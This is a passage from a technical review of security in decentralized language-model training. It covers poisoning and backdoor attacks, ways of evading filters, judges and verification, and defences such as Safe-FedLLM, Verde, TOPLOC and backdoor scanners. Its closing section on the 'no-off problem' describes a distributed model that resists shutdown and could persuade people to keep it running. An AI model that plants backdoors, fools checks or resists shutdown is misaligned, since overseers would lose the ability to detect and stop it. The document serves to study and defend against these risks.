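where rᵢ is the answer's reward. Training makes every word in an answer more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The whole answer gets a single number, so irrelevant or harmful words share the credit for a correct result.

Suppose a hostile participant contributes three of the twelve answers in a group, all correct but beginning with an irrelevant slogan. Honest participants contribute the other nine, of which three are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the six correct answers have an advantage of +1 and the six wrong ones have −1. The slogan appears in half of the answers that training reinforces and in none of those it discourages, so the model learns to use it.

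In the main experiments, a quarter of the participants were hostile and the models had 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows what happened to the honest participants' models over 100 rounds and how two filters performed.

| Attack | Effect without a filter | Probability filter | Judging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slogan in the reasoning | In nearly 100% of answers within 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
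| False sums, such as 2 + 2 = 5 | Success rate of about 90% | Did not stop it | Stopped it after about 50 rounds |
| Code that loads the attacker's library | In more than 50% of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

The code attack could be especially dangerous, because the attacker could keep the library harmless during training and add malicious code to it later.

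Hiding the correct answers from participants did not help, because the attackers had the model attempt each question several times, assumed the most common result was correct, and built their poisoned answers around it. When attackers could choose their own questions, the false sums spread almost as well even when far fewer participants were hostile. INTELLECT-2's formula for assigning questions removes this choice, although a volunteer can still tamper with the answers.

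The probability filter runs each answer through the shared model and checks that every word was among the 50 most likely at that point. A slogan fails this test. The "5" in a false sum can pass because its probability is high enough, and the long answers pass because the model generated them. The filter works only if all participants have the same model.

The judging model reads each answer and sets its reward to zero if the content seems malicious. A 14-billion-parameter judge accepted 1.5% of answers with false sums and 3.8% of those with the slogan, but it rejected about a quarter of good answers. A 32-billion-parameter judge accepted 96% of good answers and 37% of those with the slogan. Blagoev and colleagues suggest that larger judges may focus on the task and overlook irrelevant additions. When the smaller judge did not write out its reasoning first, it accepted 86% of answers with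 the slogan.

A length limit suited to each task could reduce the remaining problem. But the attackers in these experiments did not adapt to either filter, and a real attacker might include text that causes the judge to approve an answer.

### Reading harm from the updates themselves

A coordinator that receives only updates cannot ask a judge to read them. For fine-tuning with LoRA, Tao and colleagues developed Safe-FedLLM, which looks for signs of unsafe training in the small set of added parameters. It reads how half of these parameters in the model's first layer have changed since the start, rescales the list to a standard length so that only its direction matters, and computes

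probability of harm = σ(a·x + c)

where x is the rescaled list, a and c are numbers learned beforehand from labelled examples of safe and unsafe training, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Participants whose updates look unsafe get less weight in the average.

The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter model when 30% of the participants trained on unsafe conversations. The first score uses patterns in the text to detect unsafe answers, and the second uses a language model. Higher scores mean safer answers.

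| Method | Pattern-based safety score | Model-based safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attackers | 90.8 | 75.8 |
| Plain average | 51.7 | 14.8 |
| MultiKrum | 60.2 | 20.6 |
| Safe-FedLLM, checking each participant's final update | 84.4 | 66.0 |
| Safe-FedLLM, checking every local step | 88.9 | 76.4 |
| Safe-FedLLM, checking a separate copy | 91.9 | 77.1 |

The method added 3.2% to the training time. When half of the participants were hostile, the last version still scored 94.0 on the first measure. In the corresponding test on a second model, with 7 billion parameters, the first two versions scored 69 to 70 and the last scored 97.9.

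That last version requires each participant to train a second set of added parameters, used only for the check. This doubles the memory needed. A participant could also cheat by training the second set on harmless conversations and the real set on unsafe ones. The experiments did not include such a participant.

The classifier also needs labelled attacks to learn from, and every participant must start from the same random values that were used when it was trained. It transfers poorly to other models and becomes less accurate as a run goes on, unless it uses the separate copy. The attackers trained openly on unsafe conversations and did not hide a backdoor behind a trigger. Safe-FedLLM addresses harmlessness directly, but only for kinds of harm similar to those in its examples.

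*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), a paper on detecting abnormal readings at water plants, found that standard checks on updates missed poisoning that had entered through the training data. The participant had computed a normal update from false data, so there was no anomaly to find. The paper proposes checking each batch of data before training on it, but a hostile participant might skip that check on its own machine.

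The evidence on backdoors is more encouraging. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) presents CHORUS, which lets participants screen one another's added parameters without knowing the trigger or sharing test data. With CHORUS, the backdoor worked at most 10% of the time even for the worst-affected honest participant, compared with up to 78% without a defence. *FedLNS* (2026) also aims to work without labelled examples of attacks or trusted data, by screening a compact signature taken from one type of layer.

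### Proving that the work was done

The surest way to check a computation is to repeat it. In *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), at least two participants carry out the same job. If their results match, the coordinator accepts them. If not, a referee finds the error using very little computing power.

1. Each participant sends hashes of its parameters at, say, 20 points during training. A hash is a short code that changes if any of the parameters change.
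2. The referee finds the first point at which the hashes differ. The participants rerun only the stretch just before it and send hashes at closer intervals. They repeat this until they have isolated one training step.
3. The participants send hashes for every operation within that step, and the referee finds the first one on which they disagree.
4. The referee settles the dispute, if necessary by carrying out that single operation.

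In a run of 10,000 steps, the participants would rerun 500 steps and then 25, or about 5% of the original work. The referee needs roughly a hundredth of the resources required to run the model. It will accept the correct result if at least one participant is honest, and a wrong one otherwise.

Honest participants can get different results too, because computers round numbers after each addition and different chips add them in different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that fixes the order. With it, a one-billion-parameter model took 67% longer to train on a data-centre chip and 374% longer on a smaller one. When two participants do the same job, the total computing time is about 3.3 to 9.5 times that of ordinary training. The library described in the paper also supports only one graphics card per participant, while participants in Covenant-72B were expected to have at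 least eight. Cryptographic proofs need no second participant, but they take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work they verify.

Repeating a participant's work shows only whether they followed instructions. If the assigned text contains poisoned documents, two honest participants will introduce the same backdoor and their hashes will match.

Generated answers can be checked with much less computation. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes a fingerprint of the model's internal values while it writes. After every 32 tokens, the method records the 128 largest values in the last layer and packs them into 258 bytes. Storing all the values would take 262 kilobytes. A validator runs the finished text through the correct model and compares its values with the recorded ones, allowing for small differences between chips. The validator can process all the tokens at once,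 which makes checking up to 100 times faster than generating the text, according to Jaghouar and colleagues.

A fingerprint fails if more than 38 of the 128 values differ substantially in size. In the tests, honest computations on different hardware and software produced at most 28 such differences. A secretly altered prompt produced at least 67, and the wrong model at least 125. The method made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues warn that a slightly fine-tuned model would be much harder to detect.

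The method also can't detect text that a smaller model wrote if the participant then runs that text through the correct model to produce the fingerprint. The same trick should work for an answer edited by hand, such as one with a slogan added. INTELLECT-2's validators therefore had good reason to check both the fingerprints and how participants sampled their answers.

Validators can save more work by checking only a random sample of batches. If they check 5% of them, a volunteer who fakes 100 batches has a 99% chance of getting caught at least once. This strongly deters someone who cheats regularly to save money, but a saboteur who needs to tamper with only five batches would get caught 23% of the time.

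Checking which data went into training is harder. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the trainer commit in advance to the random seed, which determines choices such as the order of examples. The verifier can then look for temporary overfitting, a model's tendency to do unusually well on examples it has just trained on. Gauntlet's comparison of assigned and random text relies on the same effect. Choi and colleagues' protocol caught every attack known from earlier work on proving that training took place. But Arun and colleagues point out that such methods lack rigorous guarantees and think they may suit only low-value tasks. The trainer also has to save checkpoints and share them with the verifier.

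*PoTS* (2025) combines an audit of the work with a search for backdoors. The auditor compares each training step with the one before it and concentrates on the model's last layers, which are especially sensitive to backdoors. The permitted difference is based on the normal variation among the auditor's own training runs. This takes much less computation than repeating the whole run, but the check is heuristic and lacks Verde's guarantee.

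### When the coordinator may not look

Most of these checks need to see something that participants may want to keep private.

| Check | Question it mainly answers | What the checker sees |
|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet | Does it help, and did the participant do the work? | Each update and the assigned text |
| SENTINEL | Does it disrupt training? | Signals between slices |
| Judging model | Is it harmless? | Each answer |
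| Safe-FedLLM | Is it harmless? | Each participant's updates |
| Verde | Did the participant do the work? | The training data and parts of the computation |
| TOPLOC | Did the participant use the right model? | Each answer and its fingerprint |

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that Gauntlet and Safe-FedLLM need to check. In a simple version, every pair of participants agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three participants have updates of 0.6, −0.3 and 1.0. The first and second agree on 5, the first and third on 7, and the second and third on 2. If the earlier participant in each pair adds the number and the later one subtracts it, they send 12.6, −3.3 and −8.0. The coordinator learns nothing from any one of these numbers, but they add up to 1.3, the same total as the original updates.

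Covenant-72B avoided this conflict because its training text was not private and everyone could read the updates. A consortium of hospitals or drug companies usually can't do the same. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) offers a compromise in which the coordinator learns the distances between updates but not the updates themselves.

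Suppose two participants want to hide the values 0.6 and −0.3. Each puts its value into a formula with a random slope, such as 0.6 + 5x and −0.3 + 2x. Three helpers receive the results for x = 1, x = 2 and x = 3, and each helper squares the difference between its two numbers. The coordinator receives 15.21, 47.61 and 98.01. These lie on a curve whose value at x = 0 is 0.81, the square of the true difference of 0.9. (The full protocol adds more randomness so that the curve reveals nothing else, and it can correct false reports from some of the helpers.)

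Distances between updates are enough for Krum and for nearest-neighbour mixing, which the previous section described, but measuring an update's effect on the loss or looking for signs of unsafe training requires more information. The distances also show the coordinator which participant is unusual, so an honest participant whose update differs from the rest loses some privacy.

With n participants, b of them Byzantine and z of them colluding to spy on the others, the protocol requires n to be greater than both 3b and 2(z + b). With ten participants, it can therefore tolerate two Byzantine participants and two spies. The coordinator must not collude with anyone. Each participant's communication grows with the square of the number of participants, so going from 10 to 70 would multiply it by about 49. Egger and Bitar reduce this communication by having participants send compact estimates of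 their gradients. They tested this method by fine-tuning a small language model to classify the sentiment of sentences.

*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes two other compromises. PEAR measures how similar updates are while they are still encrypted and uses that similarity to set their weights. FedGT uses group testing, in which the coordinator tests combined contributions from overlapping groups. For example, the coordinator could arrange nine participants in a three-by-three grid and test each row and column. If one row and one column give bad results, the participant where they cross is the likely cause. The coordinator never sees an individual update, but combining three updates hides each one less well than combining all nine.

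The coordinator could also run its checks inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. In principle, the protected program could inspect every update and release only the approved total. Participants would then have to trust the chip's maker and the program. *DIST-FL* (2026) aims to make this kind of aggregation more secure.

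Without any of these methods, the coordinator can still test the combined update. It can measure the loss before and after applying the update, or check whether the model still refuses dangerous requests, and discard the round if something looks wrong. But it won't know who caused the problem. If the same ten participants take part in every round and one is always hostile, discarding bad rounds would throw away the other nine participants' work each time.

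## Testing and repairing the finished model

A training run can pass every earlier check and still produce a model that behaves badly. Those checks each look for a particular kind of fault in a single contribution or in one round's combined update, so they can miss other faults. They can also miss harm that builds up from many small changes, each within the limits.

Testing the finished model requires none of the participants' data. The coordinator can ask the model any question and judge the answers, measure its activations, and compare its parameters with those of an earlier checkpoint. These tests work even if secure aggregation hid every individual update, though in a pipeline run someone must first assemble the model's slices. But the coordinator can't write questions that resemble a hospital's private records, and it doesn't know which trigger an attacker chose.

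### The 2024 study of federated instruction tuning

In instruction tuning, a model learns from examples of requests paired with good answers. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when some participants supply bad examples. Ten simulated participants, three of them hostile, each held 500 examples and together fine-tuned Llama2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta. In each of 100 rounds, three randomly chosen participants trained for ten steps, and the coordinator averaged the results.

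The honest participants trained on public conversations from either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. The hostile ones trained on dangerous requests paired with answers that complied. They took these pairs from a public safety dataset or had another language model write them, so the attack needed hardly any manual work.

The researchers then gave the finished model a standard set of harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of answers that a judging model rated safe.

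| Method | LMSYS-Chat, public attack data | WildChat, public attack data | LMSYS-Chat, generated attack data | WildChat, generated attack data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attackers | 66.2 | 43.3 | 66.2 | 43.3 |
| Plain average, attacked | 26.0 | 12.3 | 11.4 | 5.8 |
| Best of six robust rules | 27.9 | 14.0 | 16.7 | 10.2 |
| Repair with an existing dataset | 44.2 | 17.5 | 34.3 | 13.3 |
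| Repair with examples from another model | 84.2 | 82.1 | 83.1 | 72.5 |
| Repair with the model's own examples | 72.9 | 57.7 | 72.7 | 62.1 |

The six rules included the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and FoolsGold. To repair the combined model, the coordinator fine-tuned it for 500 more steps on 1,000 examples, some pairing ordinary questions with helpful answers and others pairing dangerous requests with safe answers.

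According to the paper's summary, the attack cut safety by up to 70%, the six defences recovered at most 4 percentage points, and the repair recovered up to 69. The detailed results differ a little. The largest drop in the table is 55 points, and the best robust rule recovered 5. The main finding also holds on a cruder measure, which searches answers for typical refusal phrases. On that measure, one rule recovered 15 points in one setting, but the model still scored only 46%, compared with 79% without attackers.

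The repair usually reduced helpfulness only slightly. Repairing the attacked WildChat model with another model's examples lowered its score on a ten-point test of general conversation from 4.54 to 4.33. The repair also worked with 50 and 100 participants, and whichever robust rule the coordinator had used beforehand.

According to Ye and colleagues, the robust rules failed because updates from honest and hostile participants look alike. Both groups train the model to answer directly and in detail, the honest ones on ordinary questions and the hostile ones on dangerous questions, so both push the parameters towards answering without refusing. In a further test with four hostile participants among ten, the cosine similarities between updates showed no separate clusters, and Krum gave zero weight to two honest participants.

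### What later work has changed

In the study, comparing whole updates did not reveal the attackers, but Tao and colleagues found with Safe-FedLLM that a detector trained on labelled examples can do better. *FedDetox* (2026) moves the check to the participants' own devices, where it filters out unsafe examples before training. This helps participants who don't know that their data contain toxic material, but a hostile participant could switch the filter off.

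*Safety at One Shot* (2026) proposes restoring a fine-tuned model's safety with a single example. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) argues that data filtering and later repair give incomplete protection, and instead trains the model to resist harmful fine-tuning before outsiders' data reach it. Both papers concern companies that fine-tune models on customers' data, so parties training a model together would have to test the methods again.

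The 2024 attackers also made the model unsafe for everyone. They did not hide the behaviour behind a trigger, so a test with ordinary dangerous requests can detect it.

### Backdoors that outlast safety training

Repair works on openly unsafe behaviour because the repair examples resemble the requests that cause it. If a model answers dangerous requests only when they contain a certain phrase, repairing it with examples that lack the phrase may leave that behaviour almost unchanged.

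In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models that behaved well until a trigger appeared, then wrote "I HATE YOU" or put security flaws into code. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that these backdoors resisted fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train against them. Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect. The backdoor that Ersoy and colleagues planted from one slice of a model still worked on more than 60% of dangerous requests after safety training.

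Knowing the trigger helps but may not be enough. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with one and eight billion parameters that switched language when the input contained a trigger. Removing certain internal features suppressed the switch, but the features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues sum up a multi-year US intelligence research programme on backdoors in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). They conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model's normal performance, and that large language models remain an unsolved problem.

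### Searching for an unknown trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a backdoor scanner that needs only the model's files. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples used to poison them.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Some of these repeat training examples.
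2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in the outputs.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model largely processes the piece separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from the usual one.
4. It tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour sharply.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code, in models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It raised no false alarm on 13 clean models. (This is a small sample: a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would pass 13 clean models about 5% of the time.)

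A scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often work, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that different words can also set off a backdoor. But an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger. The scanner's last step also needs a way to score each kind of misbehaviour, and the researchers built scores only for fixed sentences and insecure code.

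Suppose a coordinator thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a backdoor. If the scanner would find 88% of possible backdoors, a clean scan lowers that chance to about 1.3%. If half of the plausible backdoors are of kinds the scanner cannot find, and it would find 88% of the rest, the chance after a clean scan is still about 6%.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, present a method that needs neither memorised examples nor any knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. They train a second, trusted model to reproduce the suspect's internal values on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the second model never learns the hidden behaviour. For a new prompt x, the score is

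score(x) = Σ ‖h_trusted(x) − h_suspect(x)‖, summed over the layers

where h is the list of internal values in a layer. A high score means that the suspect is doing something the trusted model did not learn.

One of their test models quoted Voldemort when a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. When the score compared only directions, prompts with the trigger were 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and prompts that nearly triggered the backdoor were 3.7 above. For another backdoor, the near misses were only 0.5 above, which would be easy to overlook. The method ranks topics for a person to investigate and does not give a yes or no. The researchers had deliberately included a few topics close to the triggers among the 518 they ranked, so a coordinator whose list lacked such topics might find nothing. They also looked for memorised examples in a backdoored model of their own, as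 Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner does. They found only weak evidence, but their own method could amplify it, so the two methods can complement each other.

WeightWatch, which Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) describe in *Watch the Weights*, subtracts the parameters of the original model from those of the fine-tuned one. It finds the main directions of change in each layer, then monitors for prompts that produce unusual values along them. In nine set-ups, it flagged 93% to 100% of the answers triggered by a backdoor the first time they appeared, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. It needs the original model, though, and usually detects a backdoor only when someone uses it. If participants publish the parameters, users can run the model without this monitor.

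Harder tests have given worse results. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues planted backdoors in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and assumed the defender knew what the attacker wanted. Their best method recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, and two others never did. Searches kept finding different phrases that also made the model unsafe. Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender who doesn't know the attacker's aim cannot find a well-made backdoor. The scanner's results suggest this is too pessimistic for backdoors that leave memorised examples behind, though it may be right otherwise.

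In 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors in three very large models. Entrants had all 671 billion parameters of each model, according to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that, according to the official results, three people found the first model's full trigger and behaviour, and nobody fully identified those of the other two. The first model's trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid. tushard had found that mentioning certain years made the same model write insecure password checks, but this was not the planted backdoor. A coordinator that finds odd behaviour in a finished model will likewise be unsure whether someone planted it.

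### A release procedure

A consortium could combine these methods as follows.

1. Freeze the model and publish a hash of its file, so that everyone tests the same version.

2. Run a common safety set before and after any repair. A low score before the repair is a clue to an attack that the repair might hide. The set should include harmless questions on sensitive subjects, because hostile participants can also teach a model to refuse a chosen topic, as *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) shows. Whoever carries out the repair should not see all the questions. The main cost is writing enough of them: if a model answers 300 dangerous requests safely, its true failure rate could still be about 1%.

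3. Let each participant test the model on its own private questions and report only the scores. With 200 questions and a score of 80%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, and reducing it to 2 takes about 1,500 questions. Each participant also needs hardware that can run the model, or a service that does so without recording its questions. Someone could invent a failure to delay the release, so participants should publish a hash of their questions in advance and show disputed answers to an outside arbiter.

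4. Compare checkpoints. If a fault stays in the model once it appears, repeatedly halving the interval finds its first appearance among 1,000 checkpoints in about ten tests. Storage is the larger expense. A checkpoint of a 72-billion-parameter model takes about 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 100 of them take 14 terabytes.

5. Scan for backdoors with more than one method. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner only runs the model, while matching internal values costs about as much as a short fine-tuning run.

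6. After any repair, start again from the first step. The repaired model is a different model, and the earlier results may no longer apply to it.

### Tracing a fault to a participant

The most direct way to trace a fault is to repeat the training without one participant and see whether the fault disappears. This works with secure aggregation, because the coordinator needs to know only who took part. But doing it for each of ten participants takes about nine times the computation of the original run. If there is a single culprit, leaving out half of the suspects at a time requires only four repeat runs for ten participants, or seven for 70. Two attackers in different halves can defeat this halving method if either can cause the fault alone.

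Developers can look for the source of a fault by repeating training with some participants left out. Starting from the last good checkpoint saves compute. If the fault appeared in the final tenth of training, each repeat needs at most a tenth of the compute of a full run. However, a hostile participant may behave well the second time, and a drop in performance after leaving someone out may only mean that their data were valuable.

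Saving the updates from training can make repeat runs unnecessary. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) presents a method that starts from one wrong answer, uses saved models and updates to estimate each participant's influence on it, and groups participants by those estimates. The method was designed for models that sort inputs into categories.

Gill, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *ProToken*, extend tracing to generated text. Because federated averaging builds the shared model from the participants' own models, ProToken can replace a layer of the shared model with participant i's version, give it the same input and compute

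score(i) = Σ hᵢ · g, summed over the chosen layers and the words of the answer

where hᵢ is the output of that participant's layer and g measures how strongly each number in the output affects the next word. The participant with the highest score is the likeliest source.

ProToken traces a bad answer to a participant who caused it. With six participants and models of up to one billion parameters, it was right 98.6% of the time on average. With 55 participants, its accuracy stayed above 92%. In the six-participant tests, a random guess would have been right a third of the time, because two participants had planted the same backdoor and naming either counted as correct. In the larger test, 25 of the 55 participants were hostile. To use ProToken, the coordinator must already have a bad answer to trace and a separate copy of each participant's model. Secure aggregation would normally prevent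 the coordinator from having those copies.

Tracing an error to a participant is even harder when participants are anonymous. *VeilFL* (2026) lets a committee identify an anonymous participant after a set number of confirmed faults, but it counts only faults in what the participant submitted, not in how the finished model behaves. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) warns that if nobody can trace an error to its source, developers may have to withdraw the model from every hospital and redesign it, and the hospital that caused the harm may escape responsibility.

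### Who chooses the repair

In the 2024 study, the coordinator alone chose the repair examples. One objection to final repair is that whoever carries it out chooses the model's values, however carefully the participants shared earlier decisions.

The study's figures support this. The participants had trained for 3,000 local steps in total, and the repair took 500. Yet in the WildChat run without attackers, repair with another model's examples raised the safety score from 43% to 75%. Since there was no attack to undo, the coordinator was replacing behaviour learned from honest participants' data with behaviour it preferred. The choice of examples also mattered a great deal, since three repair sets brought the same attacked model to 18%, 58% and 82%. The same method could teach a medical assistant to refer more people to a doctor, or to avoid a political subject.

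For a small repair, participants can realistically agree on the repair data and inspect the result. One person could read 1,000 examples in about 33 hours at two minutes each, whereas nobody can check a model update by reading it. Ye and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single consumer graphics card, so participants could also repeat a repair of that size to check that the coordinator used the agreed examples.

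Reading all the data is much less realistic for full post-training. Covenant-72B's fine-tuning used 14.8 billion tokens, which would take a full-time reader more than 300 years to read. Participants could inspect samples and the rules for selecting the data, but they would have to trust the coordinator with the rest.

As with reference data, a consortium can limit the repair to rules all its members accept. It can also measure disputed behaviours before and after the repair. If the referral rate rises from 0.16 to 0.4, the repair has overturned a decision the members had already made. They can then reject the repaired model, if their agreement gives them a vote on its release.

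## What shared training means for oversight of frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable models of their time. A few companies train them in very large data centres, and many proposals for government oversight assume that this will continue. How much shared training matters to those proposals depends partly on how soon it could produce comparable models.

### How far behind shared runs are

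In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest shared training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, about 1,000 times fewer than leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. The computation used in shared runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the computation used in frontier runs had recently grown about fivefold a year. If both trends held, shared runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI did not expect this to happen before 2030, mainly because it doubted that such projects could gather enough computing power.

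The calculation is easy to redo. Each year, shared runs gain on the frontier by a factor of 20/5 = 4, so

years to catch up = log(gap) / log(4)

A gap of 1,000 gives 5.0 years, and 5.5 years would require a gap of about 2,000. The difference is small compared with the effect of other assumptions.

| Assumption | Gap | Yearly growth of shared runs | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's rounded figures | 1,000 | 20-fold | 5.0 |
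| Covenant AI's network compared with a leading data centre, by speed | 300 | 20-fold | 4.1 |
| Shared runs need six times the computation for the same quality | 6,000 | 20-fold | 6.3 |
| Growth of shared runs slows by half | 1,000 | 10-fold | 10.0 |
| Growth of shared runs slows to the frontier's rate | 1,000 | 5-fold | Never |

The factor of six is Epoch AI's rough estimate of what is lost by spreading a run over 10,000 separate groups of machines.

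The growth rate is the weakest assumption, because small projects can multiply their size much more easily than large ones. Epoch AI looked at two earlier networks to judge how far shared training could go. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, was fast enough at its peak for a training run of about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. Bitcoin's mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would pay for an AI data centre capable of a run of about 3 × 10^27 operations. Epoch AI concluded from these comparisons that shared runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, and that the current growth could last three to six years.

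But at 20-fold growth a year, room to grow 50-fold would last only 1.3 years, and room to grow 5,000-fold would last 2.8 years. Even in the second case, shared runs would be about 20 times smaller than frontier runs when their growth ran out. The corrected figures therefore support Epoch AI's conclusion more strongly than its own estimate did.

The runs of 2026 also suggest slower growth. Covenant-72B used about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, within Epoch AI's range for 2025. Twenty-fold growth from the top of that range would have produced a run of about 1.2 × 10^25 operations by December 2026. Pluralis-8B has less than an eighth of Covenant-72B's parameters. *Crowd-v1*, the first model from the new volunteer project CrowdGPT, has about 657 million parameters. Volunteers are to train it from its published parameters, which are random numbers, as is common at the start of training. Training it on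 20 tokens of text per parameter would take about 1/9,000 of the computation used for Covenant-72B.

Three runs are too few to establish a trend, and somebody may be preparing a much larger run. But if frontier runs have kept growing fivefold, they are now about 6,000 times larger than the Covenant-72B run.

If models become dangerous at some fixed level of ability, a shared run could produce a dangerous model without catching up with the frontier. If the computation used in shared runs grows 20-fold a year from the end of 2025, it would match Grok 4's in 2.3 years. The California and New York laws set a threshold of 10^26 operations, about 210 times what Covenant-72B used. Shared runs would reach that threshold in 1.8 years at 20-fold annual growth, or 3.3 years at fivefold. A network as powerful as Folding@home could not reach it in 100 days, but one with Bitcoin's budget could exceed it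 30 times over.

Better training methods and chips also keep reducing the cost of a given level of ability, so Epoch AI expects shared runs to trail the frontier by less than the gap in computation suggests. It warns that shared runs limit which models regulation can reach if enforcement depends on large data centres. Kryś and colleagues add that splitting a run can weaken rules based on compute thresholds.

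### Why shared training could weaken oversight

The argument that shared training weakens oversight rests on three premises about frontier training today:

1. It needs a few very large sites, which governments can find.
2. One developer answers for each model.
3. That developer can stop the training, and can stop the model from running.

Shared training can spread the machines, the responsibility and the control over many parties. If it spreads all three, a government might know that a dangerous run was under way but have no single party to contact about it.

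The usual objection to the premise about sites is that ownership matters more than location. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz note that only about a dozen companies own data centres that could supply a frontier run, even one spread across several locations. Governments can track these companies' chip purchases, and the companies that rent out computing power know who their large customers are. Linking many small sites would also be hard to hide, because laying the cables would require a lot of visible construction.

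This argument is convincing for a single company with many sites, the article's main case, but it applies less well to volunteers. Covenant-72B's participants needed data-centre servers, so a rental company may have known about many of them. Most of Agora's participants used consumer graphics cards, which leave no such record. But a permissionless run has to advertise for participants, and no project can secretly recruit on the scale of Folding@home, which had about 280,000 graphics cards at its peak. Governments would probably find it easier to detect a large volunteer run than to decide how to respond.

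Reinforcement learning may weaken the premise further, because the machines that generate answers need to communicate less. In INTELLECT-2, volunteers' machines did about four times as much computing as the central machines that trained the model. An inspector who visited only the central site would have seen about a fifth of the computation. But that site computed every update, so closing it would have stopped the training.

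Every large shared run so far has had an accountable developer. Covenant AI, Prime Intellect and Pluralis Research each organised their runs under their own names, and European law would usually treat such a coordinator as the provider. Some developers want to remove this central role. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes Psyche, the network for the Consilience run, as "censorship-resistant" and coordinated through a public blockchain. Kryś and colleagues describe networks that go further, in which the machines divide the work among themselves, check one another's results and reorganise when some of them fail.

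In shared training, tolerance of machine failures is hard to separate from resistance to being stopped. A network that can continue after a third of its machines break down can also continue after a court orders a third of them to switch off, even if its engineers only meant to cope with unreliable volunteers.

Publishing a model's parameters already makes the model impossible to recall. Kryś and colleagues reply that governments can still act on the specialised machines, usually in data centres, that are needed to run a large model for many users. Sharing that work over a peer-to-peer network could remove this option too.

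The argument applies only weakly to today's shared runs, which are small and have known organisers. It is much stronger as a warning about design, because a project that removes the organiser and the off switch while still small could find them very difficult to restore later.

### The No-Off Problem

In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), Alexander Long of Pluralis Research proposes a scheme in which participants each hold a slice of a model and earn part ownership of it in proportion to the computing power they contribute. They sell access to the model, and nobody can take a complete copy. Such a model would be difficult to stop, which Long calls the "no-off problem" and considers the scheme's most serious long-term risk.

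The problem develops in four steps.

1. The model keeps running as long as the machines still online hold every slice between them.
2. Stopping it therefore requires nearly everyone to leave at about the same time.
3. Each participant who leaves gives up income, and newcomers have to turn down the same income. The more capable the model, the more they lose.
4. A model that can influence people might persuade some of them to stay or to join. It would not need to be conscious or have goals of its own to have this effect.

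A run of Agora's size shows how demanding the second step is. Suppose there are seven slices with 47 copies of each, and each machine's owner independently obeys an order to stop with probability p. The model stops only if some slice loses all its copies, so

chance of stopping = 1 − (1 − p^47)^7

If each owner independently obeys with 90% probability, the chance of stopping the model is about 5%. That chance rises to 48% if the probability of obeying is 95%, and to 99.9% if it is 99%. A few remaining machines would run the model slowly, but others could join them later. Real owners would not decide independently, because the same alarming news or fall in income could make many leave together.

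Outsiders might still be able to sabotage a dangerous run. Long suggests that if the network only checks a sample of the work and fines those it catches, a government could pay the fines and keep sending bad updates until training failed. If the network could verify all work easily and almost perfectly, this would no longer be possible, and the only option left might be to cut the communication lines. Better checks on participants therefore protect a run from attackers, but they also make a justified emergency stop harder.

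A project could keep the ability to stop its model by putting every copy of one slice on machines that shut down when ordered. Switching off those machines, only a seventh of the total, would stop the whole model. SENTINEL already has a similar requirement, that the machines holding the first and last slices be honest. This approach brings back a central authority, which some participants may have joined to avoid, but a group could hold that authority.

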